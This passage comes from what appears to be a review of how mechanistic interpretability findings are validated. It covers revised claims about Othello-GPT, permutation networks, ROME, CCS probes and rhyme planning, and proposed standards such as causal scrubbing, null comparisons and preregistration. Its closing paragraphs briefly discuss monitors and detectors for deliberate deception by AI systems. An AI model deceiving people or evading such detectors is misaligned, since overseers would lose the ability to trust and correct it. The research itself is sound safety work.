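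Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as with the original method, which needed repeated gradient steps.

The main claim, that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves, survived and gained support. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also reports evidence for it from seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Only the claim about nonlinearity was wrong. The first probes were misspecified because they looked for black and white, which is how people describe the board. The board also does not fully explain how the network plays. Late in the game, the legal moves are often readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler circuits contribute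 at that stage.

### Multiplying permutations

There are 120 ways to reorder five items. Applying reordering $y$ and then reordering $x$ gives another reordering, the product $xy$. Two teams studied the same kind of small network, which has one hidden layer and is trained to output $xy$ for any $x$ and $y$, and published different descriptions of the algorithm it uses.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks multiply matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns each reordering $x$ a matrix $\rho(x)$ such that $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. In their account, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer $z$ the score

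$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$. The score is highest when $z = xy$.

In the main network, the scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the input and output weights lay almost entirely in those representations' directions. When the researchers removed the hidden-layer directions that matched $\rho(xy)$ for the larger representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the directions that matched only $\rho(x)$ or $\rho(y)$ made no difference.

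Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are the single numbers 1 and −1. They argued that the neurons test whether the product is in a coset, which is a set such as "all reorderings that send item 5 to place 1". If $y$ sends item 5 to place $k$, the product $xy$ sends item 5 to place 1 only if $x$ moves whatever is in place $k$ to place 1. A neuron can check this by assigning $y$ one of the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, depending on $k$, and assigning $x$ the negative of the number for the place that $x$ sends to place 1. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the product is in the coset. With enough such tests, the network can identify the product.

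The logits fit both accounts equally well. For the larger of the two representations, the trace of $\rho(g)$ is the number of items that $g$ leaves in place, minus 1. The matrix score for $z$ is therefore the number of items that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same place, minus 1. A network can compute this number by multiplying matrices or by counting shared cosets.

Stander and colleagues examined individual neurons and changed the networks in ways that should affect a coset circuit. Over 99% of neurons showed at least some of the expected grouping by coset. Reversing the sign of one input's signal reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if all that matters is whether the two signals cancel. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes it easier to tell zero from nonzero, lowered the loss.

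Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices of a representation may shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, as the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron shuffle its four corners. Each neuron's input weights have the form $a^\top \rho(x)\, b$, where $a$ is a fixed vector and $b$ belongs to such a set. This formula contains $\rho(x)$, as the matrix account requires, and gives the same value for all reorderings $x$ that send $b$ to the same vector, as the coset account requires. Wu and colleagues prove that input weights have this form exactly when they satisfy both descriptions.

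They also explain how the neurons work together. Summed over all pairs of vectors in $B$, the neurons give candidate $z$ the score

$$-\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b'\; \text{ReLU}\big[a^\top (b - b')\big].$$

If $z = xy$, the middle matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The largest products, those of a vector with itself, then disappear because the ReLU term is zero when $b = b'$. For a wrong answer, the matrix turns some vectors into others in the set, so large products can remain, and they lower the score because of the minus sign.

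To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network faster than trying all 14,400 inputs. They ran the programs on 100 networks. The program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% every time. The one based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and nothing useful for about half, many of which turned out to deviate from the account. The researchers claim to understand only about half the networks. They also warn that a useless guarantee is weak evidence against an account, because the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

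The revision was mainly a reinterpretation. Both teams had correctly described properties of the neurons, but each had treated its description as the full algorithm, and the evidence fitted more than one algorithm. Even the interventions had not shown which algorithm was correct, because the results went in the same direction when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset account could not explain.

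*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) now describes the two accounts as unified. Another 2023 finding, that the representations a network learns vary with the random seed, still stands, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting their distribution as a problem for mathematicians. The new account does explain why one four-dimensional representation appeared more often than another. The smallest complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the more common one and 100 for the other.

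### Locating and editing facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues investigated where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They used causal tracing, which Zhang and Nanda later re-examined. This method adds noise to the subject and restores activations. On average, the middle-layer MLP blocks had a large effect at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues then tested this location with ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP weight matrix.

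A simplified version of the edit shows how it works. If the matrix $W$ receives the vector $k$ for a subject, and we want it to output $v$ instead of $Wk$, we can replace it with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Then $W'k = v$, and the output for any vector perpendicular to $k$ stays the same. ROME uses a refined version that does less damage to other facts.

In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the subject's last token, and edits at layer 18 carried over best to reworded prompts. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with causal tracing as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

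Tracing and editing had agreed on average, however. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared them fact by fact. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to edit at a layer where tracing finds an especially strong effect. The paper found essentially no such relationship across several tracing methods, editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. Edits to the early and middle layers often worked even when tracing pointed to other layers.

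The formula for the edit suggests a reason. The edit can make a layer output a new vector for a subject whether or not that layer stored the old fact, and the answer changes if later layers respond to the new vector. A successful edit shows that the layer can override the fact, while tracing measures how much restoring an activation helps recover the original answer, so one was not a valid test of the other. Makelov and colleagues found a related problem when they changed factual answers by patching directions in MLP activations.

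Hase and colleagues refuted the claim that causal tracing shows where to edit a model, at least for the methods they tested. The editing method still works, and they still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study how models process facts.

Later work narrowed the claims about the tracing pattern and about ROME's ability to edit knowledge. Zhang and Nanda showed that the peak in the middle layers depends largely on the use of noise. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many facts do not show the claimed pattern. It also tested whether edits carry over to more than simple paraphrases. For example, changing the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome should also change the model's answers to prompts that state the relation in reverse. ROME did much worse on such reversals and on synonyms than on the edited sentence itself.

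### A probe that needs no labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding what a model "knows" without telling the probe which answers are right. The researcher turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". The probe assigns each a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big\}^2.$$

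The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from always answering ½.

Burns and colleagues introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Across six models and ten datasets, it was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. The idea was that a statement and its negation always have opposite truth values, and that few other properties would fit this pattern.

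*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proved that many other properties fit the training objective equally well. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has zero loss on any number of questions.

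This proof does not show that a probe on real activations would learn such a property, so the researchers also tested this. They randomly added "banana" or "shed" to each prompt in a task about whether film reviews were positive. The probes often learned to detect the added word instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often tracked her opinion.

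These results refuted the claim that consistency is enough to identify knowledge, so this is a clear case of non-identifiability. They did not show that the activations lack information about truth, or that CCS always finds something else. The original accuracy results stand for the prompts tested. But CCS was meant for users who have no labels, and they cannot tell whether the probe has found truth or some other prominent feature.

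### Planning rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline before the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the newline. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for another word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

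*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested whether this finding generalises to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six openly available cross-layer transcoders. It divided the finding into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and the newline contains a plan.

Only the first claim held. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention had its effect at essentially one position, but this was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. The intervention changed the generated text in only two combinations, where the new word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effect at the last token, though it was much smaller. An effect at one position may therefore show only where an intervention can most easily influence the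 next word.

These prompts left the models nothing to plan, since only the last word was missing. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the newline, intervened there, and had the models write the whole line. In one version on Gemma 2 2B, the added word was "around", and it became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The number of lines ending in its rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, but among lines that didn't contain "around", it fell from 17 to 0.

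Jacopin's search for features that directly promote rhyming words could have missed a more abstract plan. The Anthropic researchers had instead traced back from a finished line to the features behind it. The last experiment therefore used no features. It used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the third line's final word, which had a different rhyme in each poem. At every layer, Jacopin replaced the newline's activations in one poem with those from the other. The next line switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. It used only Gemma because the small Llama model did not rhyme reliably enough.

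Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than these models, and the experiments did not test it directly. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that signs of planning grow stronger with size, which would fit both sets of results. Jacopin's comparison of the two smallest Qwen3 models showed no such increase, but the effects in both were tiny.

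The original finding about Claude therefore stands, but the evidence so far is against extending it to small models. The attempted replication also needed correction. In an earlier paper, Jacopin had described the single-position effect as a replication of Anthropic's result and reported that rhyme features were active at the final token. The code had read activations from the wrong place in the network, and once this was fixed, the features' activations at that token were exactly zero.

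### Which findings get re-examined

We cannot use five well-known cases to estimate how often interpretability findings are wrong. Researchers are more likely to re-examine a finding that is famous, surprising or in conflict with another result, and a revision attracts more attention than a confirmation. If researchers rechecked 20 findings out of 1,000 because those 20 looked doubtful, and revised 15 of them, the 75% revision rate would be poor evidence of how many of the other 980 were wrong.

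Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe a similar sequence in other parts of the field, including work on indirect object identification and sparse autoencoders, in which a paper makes a causal claim without stating its assumptions and later work finds a case where one of them fails. They too chose their examples deliberately and warn against using them to estimate how common the problem is.

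Access also affects which findings researchers can check. Nanda and colleagues could test the Othello claim on the original network because Li and colleagues had published its weights, and the permutation networks are small enough that researchers can retrain many of them. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the full rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because both the model and the transcoder are proprietary. A finding may therefore lack a published correction because it is sound or because it is hard to test.

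## Proposed standards of validation, and how published work measures up

In most of these cases a second team found the problem after publication, often with an experiment the first team could have run. Researchers have since proposed tests that authors could apply to their own explanations, and rules for what a paper should disclose.

### Resampling what should not matter

Any explanation of a network implies that some changes to its activations should make no difference. In causal scrubbing, researchers make all of those changes at once:

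1. They write the explanation as a diagram of what each component computes and which earlier components it relies on.
2. They replace each component's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those on which the component should compute the same thing. If the explanation calls a component irrelevant, any input will do.
3. They work backwards from the output and choose new inputs separately for each component, so different parts of the network end up processing different inputs.
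4. They measure how much of the network's performance survives.

A common measure is the share of the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among inputs. If the three losses are 4 (random), 1.6 (scrubbed) and 1 (original), the explanation recovers 80%.

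Suppose we claim that the S-inhibition heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. GPT-2 small should then do as well as before if we replace their outputs with those from any other prompt where the repeated name has the same position. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with scrambled word information, and the logit difference dropped, so the claim leaves something out.

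Causal scrubbing catches omissions like this one, but it doesn't penalise vagueness. If we claim that everything matters, there is nothing to resample and the explanation passes perfectly. Errors can also cancel when an explanation wrongly dismisses one component that helps and another that hurts. The 13-head version of the IOI circuit, for example, left out both kinds of head and still looked faithful.

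### Tests with a known answer

Another way to test a method is to run it on a network whose mechanism is already known. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that reverses a sequence, into the weights of a transformer. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so InterpBench instead provides transformers trained to follow a specified circuit.

For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this second kind for the IOI task. Because they know which edges belong to its circuit, they can use AUROC to score how well a discovery method ranks those edges above the rest.

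Most of the benchmark uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness. Let $m$ be the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to an altered one. For a circuit $C_k$ that contains a share $k$ of the network's edges,

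$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. They test ten circuit sizes and summarise the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well, and CMD measures how far they depart from the model in either direction. If a method's circuits score 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half, the CPR of 1.0 looks good, but the CMD of 0.2 shows the mismatch. Circuits with up to a tenth of the edges cover only a tenth of the range, so both scores depend mainly on circuits much larger than those people usually try to interpret.

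Attribution methods and trained masks found the best circuits. A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods locate a variable in an activation. Distributed alignment search did best on this part, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues keep one test set private, with names and objects that appear in none of the public data, so that developers cannot tune their methods to it.

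Testing against known answers exposes methods that produce plausible but wrong circuits. It is less informative about kinds of mechanism that nobody thought to build in. Liu and Chen's detector, for example, did well on some kinds of planted pathway and badly on another. On ordinary models, MIB also has the weaknesses of faithfulness scores, which are sometimes higher for the worse of two circuits.

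### Comparison with random networks

A random network has no learned mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a general test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network, repeats it on $B$ random versions, and counts how many of them score at least as well. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

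With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, so 20 are enough for significance at the usual 5% level if the trained network beats them all. More comparisons require more networks. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the 5% threshold by 12 needs at least 239.

The paper applies the test to BERT and film reviews. Linear probes predicted from each layer's average activation whether a review was positive, and at every layer they did far better than guessing. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Even in a random network, the average of the word vectors preserves a rough record of which words the review contains. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the trained network's advantage grew in later layers, but the probes' success relative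 to guessing was not good evidence that it had.

For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. To isolate what the later layers add, a third experiment kept the trained word embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised everything after them. Probes for the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45% of the variance using the embeddings alone. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network.

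The choice of random version therefore determines what the test can show. Randomising one block tests that block's contribution, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe has fitted noise. For steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations to change behaviour, a natural comparison is a random direction of the same length. Many of these controls take little compute because they need no retraining. They remove false positives that come from the architecture or the input, as the earlier comparisons for saliency maps and SAEs did. However, a probe can score higher on the trained network than on every random network and still detect information that the trained network never uses.

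### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests for circuits.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full model on about half of all examples and do worse on the other half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on an example should be unrelated to the full model's score.
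- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge known to be superfluous. To get superfluous edges, the researchers add random paths to the circuit. An edge fails if there is good evidence that its effect does not exceed 90% of theirs.

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four found in trained transformers. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

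| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that passed some of the tests come from toy transformers, and the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's without much loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' own minimality test, but Shi and colleagues' test is harder to pass when a circuit contains backups, because it removes single edges and leaves the rest of the circuit intact.

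The equivalence test counts wins but ignores their size. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the model's would fail, and one that is far too high on half the examples and far too low on the rest would pass. In the first two tests, a circuit also passes unless the data prove a violation, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss real violations.

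They also found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so these two circuits are far from arbitrary subnetworks. Knocking out either circuit by replacing its activations with those from similar prompts did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros, and the researchers concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

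### Guarantees of stability and accuracy

The instability of circuits across datasets has led to a method with a formal guarantee. In Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, the researcher deletes each example with probability $p$, runs any discovery method on the remainder, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it. The researcher leaves out both the components that the runs consistently reject and those on which they disagree. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions about consistently selected or rejected components then survive any

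$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset.

The image experiments used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. If someone replaces one example, the 60% of runs that delete it give the same result as before. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 40 points, from 95% to 55%, so a majority still selects it. With two replaced examples, only 36% of the runs are sure to stay the same, so the guarantee covers only one edit. Raising $p$ to 0.99 extends it to 59 edits, but each run then uses about 1% of the data, which works only for large datasets.

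On GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary circuits with 58% fewer edges for IOI, 38% fewer for a harder variant of IOI, and 75% fewer for Greater-Than. On images, certified circuits were also more accurate. They scored 94% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network.

A circuit that scores 94% where its network scores 7% is not reproducing the network's behaviour. Anani and colleagues test the circuit for each class only on pictures of that class, so a "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would get a perfect score. Stability does not imply correctness either, since a discovery method that always returned the same ten edges would be perfectly stable. The certificate rules out one source of error, dependence on a few examples.

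Compact proofs give a guarantee about a network's accuracy. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is without any explanation of how it works, but a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote programs that provide compact proofs for permutation networks.

Suppose a network takes two inputs with 120 possible values each, and an explanation divides the right answer's margin over the other answers into a part from the first input, a part from the second, and an unexplained remainder. Checking all pairs takes 14,400 runs, while checking the two inputs' parts separately takes 240 calculations. If those parts are always at least 2 and 1.5, and the remainder never lowers the margin by more than 3, then the margin is at least 0.5 and the network is right on every pair. If we can only prove that the remainder lowers the margin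 by at most 4, we have no guarantee, although the network may still be right on every pair.

Anything an explanation leaves out counts against it, including behaviour on rare inputs that a sample would miss. Wu and colleagues warned that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation. A successful proof also does not rule out other explanations that would support an equally short one. The method is hard to extend to large language models because they have far more unexplained parts whose effects the proof must bound.

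### What papers should report

Some proposals concern how researchers frame and report their claims. Hu and colleagues distinguish readable information, causal effects and computational roles. They also say researchers should check how far a result depends on the measurement, and treat their choice of unit, such as neurons or attention heads, as a hypothesis. Researchers should then establish how the components' roles depend on one another, and which parts of the explanation still hold in other models or training runs.

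Their example of dependence between components comes from mice preparing to move. Both halves of a brain region are active before the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either half can therefore maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would have shown the recovery but not its source.

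Lin and Liu propose a rule borrowed from econometrics, that authors state the assumptions under which their data support a causal claim. Under this rule, an interpretability paper that makes such a claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy behind it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. It should also test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. For activation patching, typical assumptions are that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the metric captures the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues' critique of patching was about the second assumption. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could satisfy the rule with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for substance.

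Preregistration addresses the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Researchers deposit a dated plan before they run the study, so readers can tell which parts were planned, as *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) explains. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, combines it with two further steps in a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

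1. Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and test it on networks nobody has examined yet.
2. Intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls.
3. Test whether the claim holds in a new setting without adjusting anything.

Bugaud used this procedure on small recurrent networks to test a claim about hidden dimensions that do not vary with the input. The registered prediction had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks, and 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Without thresholds set in advance, some of the 13 could easily have been presented as successes. However, the procedure is for claims about populations of networks, and few teams can train hundreds of large language models.

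Preregistered studies have already produced unwelcome results. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE features, the measurements went in the opposite direction to the registered prediction. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports two outcomes that its plan listed in advance and that the researchers say they would have preferred to avoid. A registered plan can still contain a poor metric or an unsuitable control, so preregistration limits selective reporting more than it improves the experiment.

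Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want review to continue after publication. Their opening example is the dispute over permutation networks. Replications, failed extensions and criticisms often appear in forum threads or private messages, where later readers cannot find them. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for these results, guidelines that the community would draw from them, and a system that tracks which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If an experiment failed to replicate, readers could see which other claims were in doubt. They warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist for correctness. The platform's value would depend on how many researchers contributed to it.

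### Surveys of published work

Joshi and colleagues measured how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and placed the method and wording of each on a three-step scale: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened on a particular input under a different intervention. The top step also included claims that a mechanism is unique or necessary. For example, a probe provides evidence of association, but they coded "the model encodes X" as a top-step claim.

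By this standard, 53.5% of the 185 scorable claims used wording stronger than the evidence. Excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowered the figure to 47.0%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of classifications under human oversight, and seven language models then classified every claim independently. Their agreement was 0.66 for the strength of the method and 0.56 for the strength of the wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Joshi and colleagues had set a standard of 0.6 in advance, so agreement on wording fell short. The share of claims classified as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on the model.

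The results depend as much on the definitions as on the coders. The codebook ranks "encodes" at the top level, while a checklist for authors in the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Many of the mismatches between probe evidence and wording would disappear under the checklist's definition. The coders also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

A strongly worded finding can still be true, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One paper in their sample claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have replicated its results. The coders recorded whether each finding had replicated, partly replicated or failed to replicate. However, the published analysis doesn't give totals, and the code comparing replication with wording is disabled, so we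 cannot tell whether overstated claims fail to replicate more often.

Lin and Liu checked ten papers for the disclosures they recommend. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The coding can also seem harsh. For example, the IOI paper is coded as having no test that could have counted against its assumptions, although Wang and colleagues searched for missing parts of their circuit and reported large gaps.

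A second audit, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections. However, the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26.

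Reading a paper cannot show whether its code works. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reruns a study's code, tries to reproduce its results and tests its findings on new models or data. The agent evaluated 30 interpretability projects. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their claims, methods and results were consistent with each other.

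These figures don't measure how often published work fails, because AI agents produced 20 of the projects and only ten were human-written repositories. Many failures were missing packages or mismatched array sizes, which needn't affect a project's conclusion. Bai and colleagues also scored strictly, running the evaluator three times and passing a check only if all three runs passed it. If an evaluator wrongly failed a check one time in ten and its errors were independent, the check would fail 27% of the time under this rule.

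In one of the more serious failures, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the model's, but the evaluator got 0.72 because the agent had used only some of the examples. Overall, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had identified and reported 51 more. Its judgments agreed with the reviewers' over 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project, so there is no measure of how often people agree with each other.

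### Usefulness as the test

A rival view is that researchers should worry less about whether an explanation is uniquely correct and more about whether it is useful. According to Joshi and colleagues' summary, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should pick a practical task on which success would be progress towards a real goal, and judge methods by their results on it. This avoids relying on internal scores such as an SAE's reconstruction error and makes non-identifiability less of a problem.

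*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts much of this but adds that practical tasks also need null comparisons. Suppose a monitor built on SAE features catches 90% of harmful requests. If the same monitor built on a randomly initialised network catches 88%, the learned features contribute little, even if the monitor is useful. Advocates of practical tests can easily accept this point, and some benchmarks already include such comparisons. MIB, for example, used one to show that SAE features do no better than neurons.

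Joshi and colleagues also object that success on a practice task matters only if it carries over to the real one. They cite probes built on SAE features that worked on their training distribution but failed on others. In their view, researchers can't predict when a method will fail unless they know which assumptions it depends on.

Broader testing can answer part of this objection without any theory of the mechanism, and engineers can keep retesting where failures are easy to see and do little harm. Testing helps less with a detector for deliberate deception by an AI system, because researchers have few confirmed examples to test it on and might never discover a deception that it missed. The case for stricter validation is strongest for such a detector, because researchers would have to rely on evidence about what it responds to.
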